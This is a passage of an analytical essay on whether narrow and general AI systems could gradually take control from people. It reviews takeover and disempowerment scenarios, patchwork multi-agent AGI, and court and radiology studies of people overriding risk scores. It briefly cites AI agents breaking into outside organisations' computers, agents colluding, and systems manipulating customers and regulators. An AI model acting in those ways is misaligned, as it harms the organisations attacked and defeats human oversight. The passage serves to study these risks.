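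This objection is harder to answer than the claim that nobody can steer a complex society, because people who raise it accept that steering is possible and question who was doing it. It is a particular problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that institutions have served people because institutions needed people. Mowshowitz agrees with their conclusion but thinks present institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want, and get by because there is so much surplus to waste. He also points to dictators, who needed their people's work and still treated them badly. Needing people has never been enough to make a state serve them. Mowshowitz thinks this need only sets a minimum, since rulers have had to keep people alive and able to work, and to avoid provoking a rebellion.

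The data centre example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same citizens may want a constitution that protects everyone's property from sudden majorities. In that case, they miss a low-level goal because they are achieving a higher one, which Chin and colleagues' framework allows for. A majority that lasts and cares enough can also elect legislators who will change the law. This is slow, but it still counts as control if people can bear the wait. Large majorities sometimes fail because most of their members are poor or badly organised, but then other people usually have the power that the majority lacks.

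People with only a little control can also lose it. To find out whether they have, we need to compare their control before and after a system arrives. If the family's appeal against a stopped payment takes fourteen months, and appeals took just as long when caseworkers picked the files by hand, the risk model has not made the family's position worse in this respect. If appeals used to take three weeks, it may have, although budget cuts could have the same effect. Danaher's warehouse has such a baseline, because workers who shelved similar goods together could find a book without software. For a whole society, it is much harder to say what people could change before, and who could change it.

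Powerful groups can lose control slowly and without a coup. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings kept their titles while parliaments and ministers took over the decisions. But other people gained most of what the kings and aristocrats lost, so these examples are better evidence that power can change hands than that nobody ends up in charge.

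The never-had-control objection is therefore strongest against sweeping statements about what humanity is losing. It has little force against a claim about a caseworker who used to release payments on her own judgement and no longer can. It also doesn't rule out that the problem is getting worse, even though advertising and trading software were already helping people turn money into influence before language models existed.

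### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as those of earlier technologies did. Their reasoning depends on distinguishing AI methods, applications and adoption, which progress at different speeds. In slides of the same title, Narayanan illustrates this with computer programming. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the application. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The largest effects come later, when people and organisations adapt what they do. He compares the process to the electrification of factories.

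Each stage has what Kapoor and Narayanan call "speed limits". Companies have to build products, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. For example, a model that reads medical scans well is no use to a hospital until somebody connects it to patient records and doctors work out when to trust it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, several parts of the argument for joint loss of control weaken. A firm that waits would not fall hopelessly behind within a year or two. Other organisations could learn from early adopters' mistakes, and people who knew the old methods would still be around to teach them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people and organisations would mainly remain in control in a world with advanced AI.

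They found some support in an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, which they discussed in May 2026. Thompson observed that US economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures are what we would expect if AI were affecting the economy slowly, but we can learn very little from them about who makes the decisions inside an organisation. For example, a benefits agency could keep every caseworker on the payroll while all of them followed a risk model's ranking.

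Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so slow adoption offers no protection against something like the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario. They would deal with misuse through resilience, spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single point of control. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, such as emergency restrictions on what AI companies can release, partly because these limit people who have done nothing wrong. But they also say governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which they blame partly on "sclerosis" in the US federal government.

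Time only helps if institutions use it, which is a problem for the wider objection. Farrell and colleagues list some of the institutions that limited the damage from earlier technologies, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. People inside and outside those industries worked for these protections over long periods, and then had to keep revising them. This history gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't show that anyone will do the same work for credit models or pricing software.

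*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits and the idea that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Most of that dispute is about advanced AI that does not exist yet. A simpler objection applies to narrow systems, because many organisations adopted them long ago. Lenders have scored borrowers for decades, and ranked news feeds are also already in use, so speed limits can no longer delay the arrival of either.

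Adoption surveys are easy to misread for the same reason. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but their answers may leave out older scoring systems. A manager at a lender may think of its scoring model as just the credit score and answer no, even though the model would count as AI under the OECD definition that Chin and colleagues use. A landlord who subscribes to pricing software may not know how it works. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails can truthfully answer yes, even though no system makes decisions there.

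A count of firms also gives a bank with millions of customers the same weight as a café. Narrow systems could therefore affect most loans even if few firms used them, and wide use among firms would not prove that they do. To test the objection properly, researchers would need to know what share of decisions about loans, rents or benefit checks involves a system's score, and how often the final decision differs from that score.

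Slow adoption would not rule out a gradual loss of control. People may find it easier to resist a system that arrives in one week than one that takes over a little more of their work each year. A slower rollout gives an agency more time to correct its risk model, but in those years it may also lose the staff who could manage without the model.

A person can also remain formally in charge while software makes the decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. This is a second-hand impression, and he may have meant something more modest. If it happened, chief executives would keep their formal authority, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how long the change took. We would also need to know whether chief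 executives could reject the software's advice without ruining their companies.

### When societies push back

In Critch's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, things get steadily worse and nobody manages to stop them. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that real societies don't behave like this. His main objection to the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues is that they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same, as when a company's profits pay for lobbying that increases its profits. He says they leave out negative feedback, in which a change triggers something that counteracts it, as when a warm room causes a thermostat to turn off the boiler.

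He thinks this happens because the writers treat technology as the main cause of social change and give people too small a role. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He describes several ways people might redirect AI that the scenarios leave out.

How people respond to AI depends on how they interpret what it is doing. In the same way, a sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. A fairly harmless system could therefore provoke fury, while people won't react to a damaging one they don't notice.

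People also mobilise against new technology. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who protested against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which crowds broke threshing machines. More recently, activists have gone on hunger strike against AI development, others have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and Hollywood writers have demanded rules on AI through their union. Jedlička suggests that workers threatened by AI may organise better than their predecessors because many are highly skilled professionals.

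Countries also differ in how they manage their economies. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. He doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If one country kept its caseworkers in charge and did well, others could copy it. Critch would reply that the strict countries would lose business until they gave in, so this argument also depends on how much human supervision costs.

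Jedlička is right that the scenarios would be more believable if they included people who fought back and sometimes won. But his charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to fail. They discuss how the state might restrain the economy and, as Jedlička notes, a possible revolution, which they expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to suppress. Jedlička needs to show that resistance would succeed, and his evidence is thin. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

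Some of the mechanisms he describes could make control harder to recover. One is lock-in, which he illustrates with railways. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's long dispute over track width in 1846, which shows that politics can direct a technology but also that an early choice can bind people for generations. He also imagines that people whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the technology politically, though he finds an organised resistance equally plausible. If the loyalists prevailed, the result would be the kind of reinforcing feedback he criticises others for relying on. His paper, which has the stated aim of widening the range of plausible futures, gives good reasons to think that the future could branch in many directions but much weaker reasons to think that people will stay in control.

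Narrow systems are also hard to protest against. The Hollywood writers had a strong union, an identifiable group of employers and a specific threat. The woman in the benefits example deals with five organisations, and each can say that its effect on her was small. Other people in her position may not know that a model flagged them, so they have no reason to look for one another. Public anger has sometimes led governments to withdraw a system, but usually only after a scandal that people could understand.

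Conflict over AI might also leave everybody with less control. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. He thinks the most serious disruption may come from this reaction as well as from the AI itself. A society that fought hard over AI and stopped much of its spread could still end up less able to govern itself.

### Rescuing one institution with another

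Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, replies to critics by describing a pattern in their arguments. He says that when he explains how automation could reduce people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the wealth. If he then explains why a state that needs less labour and tax from its citizens might listen to them less, they say that democratic institutions and cultural values will protect people. And when he describes how culture could drift away from human interests, they suggest that economics or government may have a solution.

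He calls this a shell game, after the trick in which a pea always turns out to be under a different cup. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But he thinks a falling need for people weakens all of these institutions at once. Each time someone relies on another institution instead, that institution has to do more to keep people in power just as it is becoming less able to.

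The reply does show that the objections above depend on working institutions. Anyone who blames the bank for its credit model is relying on courts and regulators to hold the bank to account. Slow adoption helps only if governments use the extra time, and pushback works only if citizens can find out what is happening and agree on what to do. A critic should be able to explain why the institution they are relying on will still work.

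However, it can be reasonable to rely on one institution to correct another, which is why constitutions separate courts from parliaments. The shell-game charge holds only if the institutions fail together, which Kulveit asserts in the post without evidence. His argument also risks ruling out every safeguard, because he could always reply that the institution in question is weakening too. To avoid that, he would have to explain in each case how the damage happens and what we should expect to see if it doesn't.

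Kulveit thinks that many intelligent people "flinch" from the argument and turn to more familiar AI risks, and that AI companies have little incentive to ask where their work leads even if everything goes to plan. He may be right, but an objection can be correct even if people have bad motives for raising it. He presents the post as a subjective account that his co-authors have not endorsed, and he ends by admitting that he doesn't really know what is going on.

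Kulveit has a more useful answer to people who expect future AI to solve the problem. They assume that each of us will have a faithful, very capable AI system to defend our interests. He thinks a system that capable is more likely to come from a powerful company or a government, whose goals will have shaped it. By then, weaker AI systems would already have spread through those institutions and made people less important to them. The ownership objection then supports his side, because the owners' power over the system should worry everyone else.

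For today's narrow systems, though, the common cause that Kulveit describes is mostly missing. A benefits agency's risk model or a bank's credit model does not make taxpayers or voters unnecessary. If the agency treats the woman unfairly, she can still go to court or to a journalist, and neither route fails just because the agency's model did. They might fail together for other reasons, for instance if the organisations all relied on the same supplier.

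## The case that only general systems could take control

A risk model that ranks benefit claims does nothing else, so many people who are very worried about advanced AI doubt that such systems could ever take control from anybody. They accept that narrow systems do harm, some of it serious. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, for example, warns that a narrow model could help an expert develop a biological weapon, but it lists loss of control among the risks that depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a general AI system.

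*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, reserves the term AGI for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre calls systems without that combination Tool AI. He thinks people can use and probably manage these tools, but that a system with all three properties could become a rival or a replacement.

### The work between the systems

At the benefits agency, people still handle the unusual cases, settle contradictions between systems and change the systems' goals. The risk model cannot interpret a letter from a grandmother who has taken in three children and fits no category on the form. Adding narrow systems would fill some of these gaps and create others, because each new system has to work with the rest.

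Even researchers who give more alarming accounts seem to accept that only general systems could take control. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that outcompete people in almost every role, and Critch's Production Web scenario depends on software that can run companies.

People can connect narrow AI systems without controlling the result. For example, when a clerk copies a score from one system to another, the result is the same whether or not she agrees with the score. Anyone who thinks people will keep control because machines need them has to show that the people connecting the systems can change the result.

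### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) seems at first to describe narrow systems taking control. In the first part, Christiano notes that trial and error works only for goals we can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. The same method wouldn't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded. Similarly, trial and error is better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime. Institutions already tend to favour the measurable goal, and Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse by searching through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores best.

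At first, people notice when a measure no longer tracks what they care about, and they fix it. As society becomes more complex, fixing measures gets too hard for people, so they use trial and error for that as well. Companies come to profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them. Countries that slow down fall behind. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends with a sudden breakdown from which people cannot recover.

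In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow version would last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo things like click-chasing on Facebook, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would avoid catastrophe.

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took the first part of the essay to be about narrow systems and argued that they couldn't do what it described. He pointed out that extortion takes planning. A system would have to learn which threats lead to an arrest months later, and it is hard to see how anyone could train it on that. To keep a measure rising while resourceful people tried to stop it, a system would have to understand many things that are difficult to measure,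 which takes reasoning roughly as broad as a person's. A system that capable would also be easier to train towards vague goals, so there would be less reason to expect it to pursue crude ones. Ngo also doubted that millions of systems with simple goals would push society in one direction, and thought their effects would mostly cancel out.

Christiano replied under the post that he hadn't meant to single out narrow systems. He had written nothing about whether the systems were narrow or whether they were agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals. He confirmed that the systems in both parts of his essay have a detailed understanding of the world. Ngo then added a note that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his post. Christiano's essay is therefore poor support for the claim that narrow systems could take control, although its point about measurement applies to any organisation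 that judges itself by a number.

They also disagreed about Facebook's newsfeed, which Ngo thought steered the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano compared this to "a toaster steering the world towards more toast". The feed doesn't select posts because they will polarise people years later, so any polarisation is a side effect, and a better feed would not necessarily cause more of it. He thought A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and keeps the one that scores better, came closer to steering. If the company ran such tests on more people over longer periods, it would push the future towards whatever it was measuring. The toaster comparison is a good answer to the idea that a feed has plans of its own, but people can also lose control through side effects, as the two Amazon booksellers did.

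For a benefits agency, the most important part of the exchange is about how systems are checked. Ngo distinguished the cheap feedback developers use to train a system from the more expensive feedback people use to judge it once it is running. The agency might train its risk model on thousands of investigators' verdicts and then, a year later, pay for a careful study of the families it wrongly cut off. Ngo expected the later check to reveal problems, because the system would never have been trained to do well on it. Christiano expected developers to keep adjusting their systems until they passed the later checks too. Both could be right. The risk model cannot prepare for a study itself, but a supplier who wants to renew the contract can pick whichever version does best in studies. How much harm this selection does depends on how well the studies measure what families need.

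### Manipulation, addiction and essential services

The rest of Ngo's post, which he describes as very speculative, considers what narrow systems could do without general reasoning. He takes manipulation seriously because it suits such systems. Many people can supply detailed feedback, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough that old data stay useful.

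Ngo separates two kinds of manipulation. In the first, which he calls mind-hacking, an interest group uses a powerful system on a particular politician, perhaps through a video call with a person who doesn't exist. He expects the most direct forms to become illegal quickly, because powerful people are the most valuable targets. If people turn out to be very vulnerable, he thinks protective tools will become as common as spam filters, though he isn't sure they will work as well. The second kind, propaganda aimed at the public, would probably affect each person less, but it would be much harder to suppress, and its audience would be less informed and less careful. Ngo thinks its main effect would be to make a totalitarian takeover more likely.

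Ngo expects addiction to become, at worst, a large public-health problem. Plenty of people avoid heroin because they know how addictive it is, and he thinks people will learn the same about addictive apps and use tools such as website blockers. A different risk is that if a single AI system managed an essential service such as the electricity grid, one bug or virus could do enormous damage. Ngo thinks normal mechanisms will deal with this, since the problem is easy to foresee and people already distrust AI. He also points out that governments regulate finance and healthcare heavily, and that the largest technology companies have enough spare cash to resist some competitive pressure.

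These mechanisms work best when people can see a harm and avoid it. Someone who spends five hours a night on an app can delete it, but a tenant can't block her landlord's pricing software, and a borrower can't escape her credit score by learning how addictive or misleading such systems are. The borrower needs a regulator, a court or the bank to act. Ngo's confidence is least convincing for propaganda, which he admits would be hard to stop and could damage the politics that the other safeguards depend on.

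He ends by suggesting that we think about narrow AI mainly by asking what makes dictatorship, war between great powers and misuse more likely. If a dictator uses narrow systems to stay in power, most people have lost control, but to another person.

### Services that add up to general ability

The argument so far has assumed that general ability has to belong to one machine. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He looked at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, whereas earlier work had usually pictured a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing goals.

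His slides from a January 2019 workshop set out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, which Drexler calls services. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate", so as AI systems take on more of those tasks, they help to produce better AI systems, which can then automate more of the work. Eventually people could obtain a service for almost any task, including developing new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. No single service could do everything, but the collection would be general because it could keep producing whatever services were missing.

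Agents are optional in this account. In a talk at an EA Global conference, Drexler described them as useful products that provide particular services, and added that a technology base is not in itself an agent. A country could therefore rely on comprehensive services without any machine seeking power. Whether its people stayed in control would depend on who ordered the services and who could cancel them.

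*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), also by Ngo, found the ideas important but many of the conclusions doubtful. Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had expected. That surprise matters here because single models did turn out to be quite general.

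### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear in a group of agents, even if no agent in the group could do everything that people routinely do. They call this patchwork AGI.

The parts range from highly specific automated workflows to fairly general personal assistants, and they differ in their skills, tools and access to data. In the paper's example, somebody wants a financial analysis, and one agent divides up the work. Another finds market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to look for trends. The first agent combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. The example is not very striking, because one general-purpose model with a search engine and a code interpreter could do all four jobs. But businesses may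 still prefer cheaper specialists, since few would pay for the most capable model just to read invoices.

An orchestrator program could coordinate the parts by splitting up a task and sending each piece to a suitable agent. Shared communication protocols could let agents find and use one another's skills. Agents might also buy services from each other, with prices coordinating their work and nobody in charge. Software would then make the connections that narrow systems leave to people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people might still take part. They would still call the system patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only small, specialised jobs, like that of the clerk who copies scores between screens.

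A company that builds a single AGI can test it before releasing it, but a patchwork might form without anybody intending it, so there may be no developer to test it and no clear time to do so. Testing each agent separately would also not be enough, because four agents might each fail a test of financial analysis but pass it together. Agents that behave well alone might also collude, and a better orchestrator could suddenly make the group more capable without any change to the agents. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track the hardest tasks that groups can complete, and look for clusters of agents that keep working together.

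They think a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single AGI. People can record and restrict the messages and payments that pass between agents, but it is hard to see what happens inside a large model. The paper proposes controlled markets in which every agent has a verified owner and circuit breakers automatically halt unusual activity. But safety checks take time and money, so agents that run them might lose business to agents that don't. Agents might also act too often for human reviewers to keep up.

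One premise of the hypothesis has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, meaning they failed at least half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person longer than that. By May 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models improve, we have less reason to expect general ability to appear first in a group of models.

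Whether agents would organise themselves without an orchestrator is a separate question. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) studies it with a mathematical model in which pairs of agents play a game. Each agent either goes or defers, like drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without a signal for who should go, agents settle into choosing at random and average only 2.5, so a way of assigning roles would gain each agent 1.5 points on average.

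In the model, each agent has a visible record of its past actions, and the agents use these records to decide who goes. Playing a role then strengthens the record. Lasting roles emerge when a quantity called the social loop gain is greater than one:

social loop gain = persistence of records × agents' cognitive capacity × clarity of the signal between agents × strength of the rules about roles

Small differences between agents fade when the value is below one, but above one they grow until the agents have settled into different roles. If the agents play in many different situations, roles may appear one at a time or suddenly in large numbers. Puelma Touzel argues that whoever runs the platform could use the agents' records to predict which will happen, and could make coordination less likely by changing the signals.

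This theory is supported by simulations, not by observations of deployed agents, but it helps show what narrow systems lack. Because the factors multiply, agents that cannot read one another's records have a gain of zero, however capable they are. The systems used by the bank, the landlord and the benefits agency mostly have no access to each other's records, so in this model they would never develop roles. Their effects can still combine in one household's bank account without any coordination.

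### Was generality needed after all?

Tomašev and colleagues describe "patchwork AGI", a group of AI agents that communicate, delegate and use tools. People who think narrow systems can jointly take control can cite it because no single system in the group has to be general. Their opponents can reply that the group is dangerous because it is general as a whole. The opponents have the stronger argument, since Tomašev and colleagues would count a group as patchwork AGI only if its abilities were broad enough. If they are right, people could lose control without any single general AI system, but the group would still need general ability. This doesn't show that credit models and ranked feeds could together have that ability.

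The distinction between narrow and general systems may become harder to draw. The benefits agency could ask an agent built on a general-purpose model to reconcile its other systems and answer the grandmother's letter. Its caseworkers would then matter less, but because of the new agent, since the risk model would be as narrow as before. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own agents, also involved general-purpose models. Those models could plan and write code, so the incidents are not evidence about narrow systems.

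How general machines must be for people to lose control also depends on what people lose. To replace people throughout an economy, machines would probably have to be general, either individually or as a group. But one crude model and a slow appeals office can leave a family with no practical chance of recovering a payment in time. The argument that only general systems could take control is therefore strong when applied to a whole economy but weak in cases like the family's.

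### Four points of fact

Much of this dispute is about machines that don't exist yet, and studies of today's narrow systems can't settle it. But the people on each side also make assumptions about systems that organisations already use, and researchers can check those. They disagree on four points:

1. *Whether people overrule the systems that advise them.* If caseworkers often depart from a recommendation, and do so for good reasons, they are still deciding. If they almost never do, researchers need to find out why.
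2. *Whether feeds steer people.* A feed certainly changes what its users see. It is less clear how far it changes what they believe and how they vote, and whether they could easily undo the effect.
3. *Whether separate systems act together.* Ngo expects the effects of many simple systems to cancel out, while Kasirzadeh expects them to build up. Algorithmic monoculture could also make their errors coincide, and pricing systems could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.
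4. *Whether institutions can withdraw a system they depend on.* Ngo expects people to stop a use of AI that clearly harms them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the skills needed to manage without AI will eventually disappear. The test is what has happened when a court, a regulator or the organisation itself tried to correct a system or switch it off, how long that took, and whether anyone could still do the work.

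## Do officials and professionals overrule the systems that advise them?

If control has already passed to the systems, officials should accept nearly every recommendation, including the bad ones. If people still decide, they should override the systems often, and mainly when the systems are wrong. A caseworker who rejected a tenth of a risk model's flags at random would override it often but correct few of its errors. The most useful studies therefore measure both how often people agreed with the system and how good their decisions were.

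Much of the best evidence comes from American criminal courts, where many judges see a risk score before they set bail or pass sentence. Most of these scores come from simple checklists, which are about as narrow as a system can be. Somebody adds up points for things like age and earlier convictions, and the total puts the defendant in a category.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to choose them. The score came into use statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If a defendant scored low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing papers recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

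Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. These defendants were very similar, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative punishment received one, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

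The departures tended to favor young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised a defendant's score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges, and the prosecutors who negotiated many of the sentences, continued to pursue leniency for the young even though the score worked against it.

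The state did less well with its goals. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young offenders would have received longer sentences. So judges kept some control over who went to prison by using their discretion, which reduced the control of the people who had commissioned the score.

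Virginia's judges clearly did not follow the score automatically, but ignoring it also took little effort. The ticked box widened the range of sentences that complied with the state's guidelines, so a judge who passed the usual sentence was still within them and didn't have to justify it in writing. Overruling a system takes more work for a caseworker who has to fill in a form and find a supervisor every time she releases a flagged payment.

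Following the score could also protect a judge from blame. Virginia's second score, for sex offenders, could only recommend longer sentences, yet average sentences for this group fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may shield a judge from blame if the defendant later commits another crime. Albright found something similar in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which used a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. This is consistent with the idea that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, and so can influence judges even when they provide no new information.

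### Two trials of a bail score

Randomised trials give a cleaner test. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first real-world trial of a risk score's effect on judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

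Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the same trial more closely in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). When the judge had not seen the PSA, the decision differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would probably have led to worse decisions, largely by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

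A second trial, reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges often departed from the PSA's recommendation, although the conditions looked ideal for rubber-stamping. They decided online from a file, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in half the cases, the PSA. In 46.1% of the cases where judges saw the PSA, they required cash bail although it recommended release, compared with 52.7% of the cases where they did not see it. In roughly another 5% of cases in each group, judges released somebody against the recommendation.

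Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. That is surprisingly small if people tend to defer to machines. Judges in Utah were much harsher than the score, so disagreement with it doesn't always mean leniency.

A judge who rejects a high risk score hasn't necessarily made a mistake. As Imai, Shin and colleagues point out, a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases the defendant without bail, not how bail would change the outcome. Some defendants will offend, and others will stay out of trouble, whether or not the judge sets bail. Bail prevents some of the rest from committing a crime, but it may cause a few to commit one, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A judge may therefore accept that a defendant is high-risk and still reasonably conclude that bail would do no good.

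### Whether judges' overrides help

It is hard to tell whether judges override the right recommendations, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem with 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, cases were assigned almost at random among the city's 62 judges. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases show roughly how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

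The comparison also has to account for how lenient each judge is. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the people she released with their estimate of the rate among the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Because both groups are the same size, the difference between the rates reflects which defendants she chose to release, not how many.

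The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

The better and worse judges had similar politics and years of experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better judges seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Irrelevant events easily influenced the weaker judges. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that after hearing the case of somebody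 arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next. The better judges did not change their decisions after such cases.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve these decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behavior. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

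These results weaken the case that people are still in control. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving a goal. A judge whose overrides work no better than chance still decides who is released, but in those cases she doesn't control how much misconduct follows.

The results also differ from those in Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, but the two studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and counted misconduct. The scores and the judges were different too, so neither study shows that people or algorithms are better in general. The city also could not reserve discretion for its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

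### Doctors who underuse advice and doctors who follow it too far

Radiologists also ignore useful advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists worked with and without AI predictions, and with and without patient information that the AI lacked. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

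Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own opinions when both relied partly on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI system both base a diagnosis on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an X-ray and a blood test. A radiologist can therefore be too sceptical of the AI when it disagrees with her and too reassured when it agrees.

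An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests almost the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

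Even the experts came close to rubber-stamping the suggestions. But the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made almost a third of the later ones wrong, an error rate no hospital would tolerate for long in a real product. The experiment shows how strongly trust can influence professionals, but it doesn't measure how often AI misleads them at work.

### Advice from language models

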